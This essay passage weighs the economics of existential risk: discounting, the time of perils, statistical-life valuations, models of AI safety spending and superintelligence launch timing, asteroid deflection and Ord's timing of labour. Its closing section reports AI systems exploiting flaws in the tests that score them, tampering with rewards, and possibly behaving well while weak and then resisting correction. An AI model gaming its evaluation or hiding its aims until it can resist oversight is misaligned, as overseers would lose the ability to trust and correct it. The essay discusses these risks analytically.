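All these results assume either that the risk stays at its present level or that a programme lowers it by the same proportion for ever. Many people who think the present risk is high also think it will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a period in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that humanity is in such a period and will be much safer if it survives.

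Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries at a risk of r each, and then drops to a lower level for ever. Write V for the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f · r(1 − r)^(N−1) · V.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed one century. The second is the value of the safe future multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it. The table gives the total, in centuries, for a programme that cuts a 20 per cent risk by a tenth.

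| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

Both conditions matter. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving, and making one century safer hardly improves the odds. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent risk of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

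If the danger is confined to this century, a high risk no longer weakens the case for prevention. The second term becomes frV, so cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth adds ten times as much expected value from the safe future as cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. He notes that people who think it is high today usually blame new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful. He examines three reasons to expect a safer future.

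**Growing wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad objects that this account lacks detail and that familiar kinds of progress fall far short of the change the hypothesis needs. If the world united, a government that now answers for 5 per cent of the world's population would answer for all of it, so the importance it gives to extinction might rise twentyfold. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the rise would be less than sevenfold.

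**Growing wealth.** In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. If they do this optimally, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas most of the people he is answering worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And countries may spend far less on safety than is optimal, because each would rather the others paid.

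Humanity would be safer from asteroids and volcanoes if people lived on several planets. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total from all causes at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligent machine or an engineered pathogen that had already overrun the Earth. Settlements light years apart might have time to prepare, but they are many millennia in the future.

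Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every other risk. This leaves a gap in his case, because *Extinction risk and longtermism* relies partly on that possibility. In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In the later article he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive, which is as much as his objections support.

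Another reply is that a constant hazard rate misdescribes some dangers. An asteroid can strike in any century, so the cumulative chance of a strike keeps growing. But humanity may go through the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that such AI may be impossible, in which case it never posed any danger. This uncertainty does not recur each century, so compounding it makes no sense.

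*The discount rate is not zero*, another essay on the same forum, argues that dangers tend to persist because AI that is safe at first could become unsafe later, people keep inventing new threats, and dangerous technology gets cheaper. Its author assumes a lasting risk of one in 10,000 a year, which gives humanity about 8,200 more years on average, but admits this is a guess. A commenter replies that cheap detection of pathogens, settlements in space and treaties enforced by AI could make civilisation stable for a very long time, and thinks this is more likely than not. Another commenter suspects that rogue AI alone could keep the risk at 1 to 5 per cent a century.

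### Uncertainty about the risk itself

Nobody knows which of these pictures is right, and the uncertainty changes the calculation. Suppose there is an equal chance that the risk is 20 per cent a century for ever and that it is 0.1 per cent for ever. The future is worth 4 centuries in the first case and 999 in the second, for an average of about 500. Averaging the two risks first would give 10 per cent a century and a future worth only 9 centuries. That is a mistake, because a world with a 20 per cent risk rarely lasts long. If humanity is still alive after ten centuries, the odds are nine to one that the risk was low all along. By the same reasoning, an uncertain discount rate falls over time towards its lowest possible value.

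Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction also makes Stern's long-range figures less bleak. Stern uses a rate of 0.1 per cent, while Ng thinks the risk is 0.01 per cent or less. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be right, humanity has an 18 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, compared with less than one in 22,000 at Stern's rate alone.

A more valuable future doesn't always make prevention more valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth ten years at both the high and the low risk in the first example, so its average value is also ten years. Uncertainty about a constant risk raises the value only of programmes that cut the risk by a fixed amount. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth six months at the high risk and 100 years at the low one, or about 50 years on average.

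Uncertainty about whether the danger will pass has a larger effect. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century, and after two centuries it will either drop to 0.1 per cent or stay at 20 per cent for ever. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 90 years of the world's welfare, and at 10 per cent about 170, compared with 10 years if the danger is sure to last. When a reader asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5 per cent the same cut would be worth 18 years, and at 50 per cent about 800.

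## What follows if only people alive today count

Most of the loss in the calculations so far falls on people who don't exist yet and never will if humanity dies out. Many people doubt that their absence would be a loss. But even if future generations get no weight, a catastrophe kills the people who are alive when it happens, and governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives, which they use for road safety and air pollution.

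### The price of a small risk

The method starts from what people will pay to make themselves slightly safer. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the combined price of many small reductions in risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to be killed for $10 million.

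Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

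Take a country of 340 million people, roughly the size of the United States, and a programme that lowers the chance of everyone dying in ten years' time by one in a thousand. It saves 340,000 statistical lives. At $10 million each they are worth $3.4 trillion, and at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year the programme is worth

$3.4 trillion / 1.02¹⁰ ≈ $2.8 trillion

today. That is about $8,200 per person, or a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year.

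If the same danger is fifty years away, the figure drops to about $1.3 trillion, but this still counts everyone alive then. If only people alive today count, and a third of them are still living in fifty years, the figure drops to about $420 billion. Those survivors will also be old, with fewer years to lose. By 2150 almost nobody alive today will be left, so on this view preventing extinction in that year would be worth almost nothing, whatever the discount rate.

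Ignoring everyone not yet born supports the argument from distance more strongly than a moderate discount rate does. It is also a harsh view, because it gives no weight to the deaths of children born in 2060 and killed in 2090. A person can object to those deaths even while doubting that it matters whether future people ever exist.

Prices for small risks are a doubtful guide to what people would pay to prevent extinction. Researchers usually measure them for changes of around one in 10,000, and the price can't keep rising in proportion to the risk. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Wage data also measure the extra pay people accept for a risk to themselves alone. Extinction would kill their families and friends too, so they might pay considerably more to prevent it. Scaling up the price of a small risk could therefore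 overstate or understate the value of preventing extinction, and wage data can't show which.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance that one of these three causes such a catastrophe at 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. On those figures, an American alive today would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

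Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is of existential risk, so it includes futures in which people survive. Treating all of it as a risk of five billion deaths probably overstates the number of deaths from AI.

The programme they propose includes prototype vaccines, a network that searches waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their main calculation uses cautious assumptions:

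- A catastrophe kills five ninths of Americans, so the programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- Each statistical life is worth $7 million, the bottom of the official range.
- The government pays the whole cost at the start, and the benefit arrives only after ten years.
- The discount rate is 7 per cent, the highest in the American guidance.

The programme's benefit is $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth $517 billion to them. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

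The size of the risk reduction matters more here than the discount rate. Over ten years, lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 per cent multiplies the benefit by less than 1.5, while raising the risk reduction from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points multiplies it by five. Under the cautious assumptions, the programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk by at least 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. They imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the evidence, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

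The discount rate would matter much more if the danger were fifty years away and the cost still had to be paid today. The cautious estimate of the benefit would be $43 billion at 7 per cent and $290 billion at 3 per cent, both less than the cost. If the value of a life rose by 2 per cent a year along with incomes, the benefit at 3 per cent would be about $780 billion.

Shulman and Thornley, who don't claim that future generations are worthless, think no democratic government could keep up a policy built on the overwhelming value of future lives, because it would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They also expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures would pass and further spending achieves less and less.

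Refuges are an exception, because a bunker that lets a few thousand people rebuild civilisation saves hardly anyone now alive and so has little value under the method. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges from what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

### Jones on spending against AI risk

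The Stanford economist Charles Jones gets much larger numbers from similar premises. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who must divide her income between consumption and safety until a date when AI either kills everyone or doesn't. She cares only about her own remaining life. She should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar would do her as much good if she spent it on herself. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, this gives

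s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of her remaining life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at average consumption of $56,000 a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the product of the three is 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8 per cent of her income.

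Jones's full model starts from a 1 per cent risk in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He discounts at about 1 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes.

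| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to those alive today also count | 29.5% |

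When the danger is more distant, the person in the model spends a smaller share of GDP each year because she has longer to do the work, but she spends more in total. Ten years at 15.8 per cent adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, and twenty years at 10.2 per cent to about 2. The discount rate has little influence over such a short period. If it rises to 3 per cent a year and the value of a life stays at $10 million, Jones's equations give a yearly share of 13.6 per cent.

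Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable, including a risk between zero and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. With his other starting values unchanged, the best amount drops to zero once the risk is below about 0.25 per cent.

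The jump from 1.8 to 15.8 per cent comes almost entirely from the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. It is set at 0.01 in the rough calculation and about 0.28 in the full model. At 15.8 per cent of GDP, the United States would spend about $4.6 trillion a year on AI safety, whereas Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade. It is hard to believe that so much money could be spent usefully that quickly. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. But his result does support spending much more than $1 billion a year if the risk is near 1 per cent and spending reduces it somewhat.

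Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, considers a wider choice, weighing the benefits of AI against the risk of an existential catastrophe. Jones studied that trade-off in 2024, in a model where AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. He was surprised to find that people should accept fairly large risks if AI also lowers mortality.

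### Lives lost by waiting

If only people alive today count, the deaths that occur while they wait for a life-saving technology are a reason not to delay it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If some future technology could prevent most of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean tens of millions more deaths. The same technology might kill all eight billion people. Counting only deaths among people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, because 62 million is about 0.8 per cent of eight billion.

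The argument applies only to dangers that come with a large benefit. An asteroid offers no benefit, so deflecting it costs present people only money. AI is the usual example because the systems that might cause extinction might also speed up medical research enough to cure most diseases and slow ageing.

Some advocates of faster AI development add that the usual case for delay assumes a future without humans would be worthless. If AI systems replaced humanity and lived valuable lives, they say, the distant future would not be lost, and the choice about delay should rest on the interests of people now alive. This argument depends on whether such systems would have experiences and whether their lives would be good, and nobody has good evidence on either question. Someone who is unsure still has reason to avoid the risk, since a mistake could not be undone.

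An earlier model in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the one-off risk of launching advanced AI with the continuing risk of other catastrophes while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

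In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would affect people alive today. He reaches very different conclusions from those of his paper on astronomical waste, which put reducing existential risk first. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

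He assumes that people now have forty years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it ends ageing and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, as long as the chance of disaster x satisfies

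(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only twenty years of life, the limit is 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent is a break-even point for average life expectancy, which doesn't make it an acceptable risk. An average can rise even if nearly everybody is killed, provided the few survivors live long enough. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he is older than most of those who would have to wait under the model.

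Waiting is also an option, and the main model asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly rate at which people die before the launch, and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The risk of disaster at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Bostrom finds that average life expectancy is highest if the launch comes at

t = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is zero or less. His equation also implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

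(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With forty years of life left, m₀ is 2.5 per cent. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 18.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the launch should therefore wait about eight months for it to fall to the threshold.

Faster progress in safety lowers the level of risk at which people should launch, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more. If research halved the risk every year, people should wait 2.6 years and launch when the risk reached 3.4 per cent. If it removed only 1 per cent of the risk a year, they should launch at once, because too many people would die waiting for a small reduction in risk. Spending on safety could thus remove much of the danger to people alive today without a long delay, which makes Jones's proposal compatible with Bostrom's.

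Bostrom also considers safety progress that comes in bursts. He expects safety research to be most productive just after a system is built, when researchers can test it directly, and then to slow down. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Tests that show how dangerous a system is improve the outcome further if the people in charge will act on the results.

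He does not recommend a particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by pushing development into secret military programmes or less careful countries.

#### How many people die while waiting

The constant death rate is a weak point in the model. It sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At 2.5 per cent, about 22 per cent of people would die of ordinary causes in the next ten years, whereas Shulman and Thornley project 6.45 per cent for the United States. Forty years is a reasonable average for the time people have left, but most of them will die in old age rather than at a constant rate from now on.

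This matters a great deal for short delays. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the best policy under the formula is to wait until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, and the best delay for a 20 per cent risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but a model with realistic ages would still give a considerably longer delay than Bostrom's.

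### The inputs that decide between waiting and launching

The next table starts from Bostrom's case of a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year and changes one or two assumptions at a time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays for different risks, for faster or slower safety progress and for a 3 per cent discount rate. The other delays follow from its equations.

| Assumption changed | Best delay |
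|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Initial risk is 5% | None |
| Initial risk is 50% | 9.4 years |
| Safety research removes 1% of the risk a year | None |
| Safety research removes 50% of the risk a year | 2.6 years |
| Success gives 60 years of life, not 1,400 | 10.8 years |
| People have 10 years left to live | None |
| People have 60 years left to live | 4 years |
| 0.8% of people die each year | About 11 years |
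| Discount rate is 3% | 2.6 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6 months |
| Discount rate is 3% and life after success is twice as good | None |

Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, since they may not live to see a late one. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, because those people have less to lose and often less time left. A healthy twenty-year-old should prefer to wait. Many older people care about their grandchildren and many younger ones about their parents, and Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

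The answer also depends on whether people care about their own survival or humanity's. Suppose the risk from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, the rate Stern used for extinction, and that a successful launch would end it. Under the same formula, the best choice for humanity's survival is to wait until the risk of disaster is below 1 per cent, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20 per cent. The wait is so long because humanity is much less likely to go extinct in a given year than any one person is to die.

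Discounting the future can weaken or strengthen the case for caution. Without discounting, a successful launch offers 1,400 years of life in place of forty. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, those lifespans are worth about 33 and 18 years. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Waiting for more safety also becomes more attractive, because a person who cares little about the distant future has little reason to risk the next few decades for centuries of extra life.

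If life after a successful launch would also be much better, discounting shortens the best delay instead of lengthening it, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent. A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years if life would be no better than now, but shortens it from 9.2 to 6.7 years if life would be twice as good.

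## When preventive work should start

Superintelligence is a special case because launching it could bring both the danger and the benefit. The timing of most preventive work is a simpler question. If a future catastrophe matters as much as one today, and people know when it will come, should they start preventing it this year or in thirty years?

When preventive work should start depends on both the date of the catastrophe and how long the work takes. If a threat arrives in year t and preventing it takes L years (the lead time), the last safe year to start is t − L. A threat due in 2090 that takes sixty years to prevent is therefore more urgent than one due in 2060 that takes ten, because work on the first must start by 2030, while work on the second can wait until 2050.

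People may also have good reason to start before the last safe year. As before, work begun in year s lowers the probability of a loss H by p(s) and costs C(s), now measured in present value. Waiting one more year is worthwhile only if

C(s) − C(s + 1) > [p(s) − p(s + 1)] · H.

Delaying preventive work saves money but gives up some protection. A harm's distance in time favours delay only if it makes the lost protection small.

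### What a delay saves

Money set aside today earns interest until someone spends it. At 3 per cent a year, $14.9 billion grows to $20 billion in ten years, so postponing Matheny's $20 billion asteroid defence by ten years makes it about 26 per cent cheaper in present value. A fifty-year delay makes it 77 per cent cheaper. The saving shrinks if the work becomes more expensive. Much of the cost is skilled labour, and wages usually rise as an economy grows. If the price of the defence rises by 2 per cent a year, a ten-year delay saves only 9 per cent.

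Even a small loss of protection can outweigh the interest. Postponing the defence by one year saves about $580 million. If an asteroid will certainly kill all eight billion people unless the defence works, and each life is valued at $4,000, the cost of saving one with bednets, the lives at stake are worth $32 trillion. Even at that low value per life, the delay is a mistake if it lowers the chance of success by more than about one in 55,000. Interest matters more when the threat is unlikely. If the asteroid has only one chance in a thousand of hitting, that threshold rises to about one in 55.

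### Pushing an asteroid

Asteroids are a good physical example of how delay makes prevention harder. A spacecraft that speeds an asteroid up slightly puts it into a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. The asteroid then arrives a little late at the place where it would have hit the Earth, and every further lap makes it later still. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) gives the shift as

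δM = −(3/2) · (√μ / a^(5/2)) · Δt · δa.

Here δM is the change in the asteroid's position along its orbit, measured as an angle. The size of the orbit is a, and the push changes it by δa. The strength of the Sun's gravity is μ, and Δt is the time between the push and the predicted impact. Doubling Δt doubles δM.

For a nearly circular orbit the equation becomes very simple. An asteroid on such an orbit moves at a speed v equal to √(μ/a), and changing that speed by Δv changes a by 2a · Δv/v. Substituting this for δa and multiplying the angle by a gives a shift, in distance, of

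3 · Δv · Δt.

Moving an asteroid by the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, requires changing its speed by 6.7 millimetres per second if the push comes ten years before impact, and by 1.3 millimetres per second if it comes fifty years before.

NASA has tried such a push. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft (the Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, a moon about 150 metres across that circles the larger asteroid Didymos. According to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025), the mission aimed to change the moon's orbital period by at least 73 seconds. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023) reports a measured change of 33 minutes, give or take one minute. Rock flying off the surface added a good deal to the spacecraft's push. Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to circle Didymos at a distance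 of about 1.2 kilometres, so a 33-minute change means the crash slowed it by about 2.7 millimetres per second.

The table applies the simple formula to an asteroid like Dimorphos, but one that orbits the Sun alone and is on course to hit the Earth. It shows the push needed to move the asteroid by one Earth radius and how many crashes like DART's would provide that push.

| Years before impact | Change in speed needed | Crashes like DART's |
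|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 mm/s | 5 |
| 10 | 6.7 mm/s | 2.5 |
| 25 | 2.7 mm/s | 1 |
| 50 | 1.3 mm/s | 0.5 |

These are rough figures, because real orbits are less regular and the Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise miss. Simulations support the general pattern. *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Greenstreet, 2019) describes a study that simulated pushing 10,000 asteroids on course for the Earth, at dates from ten to fifty years before impact. Later pushes had to be stronger, but deflection was still possible ten years before impact.

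DART also changed the path of Didymos and Dimorphos around the Sun, but only slightly, because Didymos is far heavier than its moon. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) puts the change in the pair's speed at 11.7 millionths of a metre per second. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun* converts this to about 370 metres a year. At that rate, the pair would take thousands of years to move by one Earth radius.

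#### Deadlines before the impact

Preventing a disaster can become much harder long before the disaster would happen. In 2006, astronomers thought the asteroid Apophis had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2036. It would do so only if it flew through a narrow region of space, called a keyhole, when it passed the Earth in 2029. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper from that year, estimates that changing the asteroid's speed by as little as half a millionth of a metre per second before 2020 could make it miss the keyhole. After 2029, the change would have to be about 100,000 times larger. Someone who considered only the impact date would have overlooked that deflecting Apophis would become much harder seven years earlier.

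Astronomers have now ruled out an impact by the asteroid Apophis for at least a century. An early mission to deflect it would have wasted money, but the early tracking that ruled out an impact was well worth doing.

*Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) explains that the asteroids easiest to deflect are often those that pass close to a planet before they reach Earth. The planet's gravity magnifies the effect of a small push, but it also magnifies small errors in the measured orbit, so these asteroids are the hardest to identify as threats. *Required deflection impulses as a function of time before impact* (2019) reports that the share of asteroids that are easy to deflect rises with lead time. Starting early can therefore make the required push very small, but leave people unsure whether it is needed.

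#### Waiting for a better spacecraft

Better tools can partly compensate for a late start. *Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020) proposes leaving a spacecraft attached to the last stage of its rocket so that both hit the asteroid. In one scenario, the extra mass would shorten the lead time needed by at least fifteen years. In another, it would cut the number of launches needed to deflect an asteroid the size of Bennu, about 500 metres across, from 32 to 9.

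Each launch would then give the asteroid about 3.6 times as much push. Suppose a similar asteroid will hit in fifty years and the new design isn't ready. Waiting twenty-five years doubles the push required, but the new design still needs 44 per cent fewer launches than using the old one at once. Waiting forty years multiplies the push required by five, and the new design then needs 40 per cent more launches. Under the simple formula, waiting saves launches only if the new spacecraft reaches the asteroid more than about fourteen years before the impact.

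The calculation assumes that engineers develop the new design in the meantime, so people who wait for better tools still need someone to do that work before the deadline. DART was early work of this kind, since Dimorphos posed no threat. According to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, the European spacecraft Hera has now reached Dimorphos to measure its mass and the effects of the crash, which should help engineers predict how other asteroids would respond.

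Warning time also determines which defenses against an asteroid are available. The American National Academies judge that a "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and slowly pulls it with its own gravity, usually needs decades of warning. Crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid or setting off a nuclear explosion near it needs years to decades. With very little warning, people can only take shelter or evacuate, which may save many lives in a small impact but would be little help in one that threatened human extinction.

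### Ord on the timing of labour

Asteroid engineers know the laws of motion and can calculate the effect of a delay. For less familiar threats, it is often unclear what work would help. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that different kinds of work are best done at different times. He compared five effects, four of which favour working sooner and one later.

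The effect that favours delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to prevent it. He imagines a woman who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Nobody could blame her for failing to predict this, but she could have achieved more by working later. Ord thinks specific research done decades early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have nearer the time.

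Course setting means finding the right direction for a long effort and switching to it. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong danger, correcting this in the first year prevents decades of misdirected work, but by the last year almost all of that work has been done.

Self-improvement is any lasting gain in ability that takes little to maintain. A student who earns a degree at twenty can use it for longer than one who earns it at fifty. Organisations also benefit for longer if they become more efficient or gain political influence early, and Ord thinks making them less likely to collapse is particularly important.

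Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Someone can invest an hour's wages at a few per cent interest and, two or three decades later, pay for two hours of work. Recruiting may do much better, because recruits can recruit others. Ord suggests that an early hour of this work could well produce a hundred later hours. That is optimistic for a threat thirty years away, because a hundredfold increase takes 25 years if a movement grows by 20 per cent a year and 48 years at 10 per cent. Ord expects growth to level off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, and warns that growing too fast could change its values or break it up.

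The last effect, serial depth, arises when each stage of the work must be finished before the next can begin. No number of builders can start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper until the ninth is standing. If research on a danger has five such stages of six years each, it takes thirty years, and doubling the staff in the final decade may not help much. Ord is least certain about this reason for starting early. The examples he knows from business cover only a couple of years, and he can't say how far ahead research on existential risk would have to begin.

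#### Which work belongs early

Ord concludes that course setting, self-improvement, growth and building up flexible resources such as money and influence should come early. Direct work on a particular danger should come later, as long as enough time remains for all its stages. He thinks early growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same labour later, and he puts early research at a tenth of its later value. Together, these figures would make an early hour of recruiting worth a hundred times as much as an hour of specialised research in the same year. Both figures are guesses, so the hundredfold difference deserves little confidence.

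Ord allows several exceptions. Some early research may be necessary to find out whether a danger is real, to win academic respect for the subject, or to hold a movement together. He values such research mainly for its effect on later work. In a postscript to one version, he credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason for early research, which applies when nobody knows when the threat will arrive.

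When the Global Priorities Project posted Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers saw more value in direct research than he did. One commenter argued that interesting research attracts researchers, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it. He added that people learn things from concrete work that they can't learn from planning, and that a movement that saves its effort for later may not last that long.

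Another commenter suggested that people who start early contribute more because they do a larger share of the total work. Someone replied that if they take the easiest problems, they leave only harder ones for those who come later, so the two effects should cancel out. That is right if the same problems get solved by the deadline either way. Starting early still helps if later researchers can build on the early solutions or would otherwise run out of time.

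Ord's ordering is sensible for a threat thirty years away, but it needs a date for switching to direct work, because recruiting helps only if the recruits eventually do that work. If direct research takes fifteen years, a movement must have enough researchers fifteen years before the threat arrives, and the later people join after that, the less they will contribute. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years after 2014, based on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040. A shorter forecast would have left less time for growth and required an earlier switch.

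### The case for early AI safety work in 2015

A year after Ord's essay, writers who worried about AI were debating whether anyone could usefully work on its dangers yet. Sceptics compared the attempt to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. The comparison illustrates what Ord called nearsightedness, because nobody in 1945 could have known what form hacking would take.

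Supporters of an early start replied that some problems don't depend on the details of a machine. For a system that learns by seeking a reward, tampering with the reward may be easier than doing its task. A system may also follow an order literally in a way that its owner would hate. Researchers could describe and begin to study these problems before anyone had built a powerful system.

The supporters also gave three reasons not to leave the work to later researchers, who would know more. Tests on weak systems might be misleading, because a system could behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. AI might go from human to far greater ability in days or months, leaving no time for research. Even 25 years might be too short. In 1956, leading researchers hoped to make great progress on computers' use of language in two months, but it took decades.

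The supporters expected future AI to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, or formal rules for making decisions. Companies now train leading language models partly by reinforcement learning, and researchers have caught such models exploiting flaws in the tests that score them, so the supporters were right to warn about tampering with rewards. They were less accurate about how people would give AI its aims. They expected programmers to design AI from the start to want to do what people mean, whereas today's developers rely mainly on large amounts of text, examples and feedback. Language models usually understand ordinary requests, but that doesn't guarantee that they will act on that understanding.

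The warnings about a sudden leap beyond human ability, and about systems that turn on people only once they are strong enough, can't be checked in the same way, because both concern machines far more capable than people. Good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence against the second warning, since systems that would later turn on people would also behave well while they were weak.

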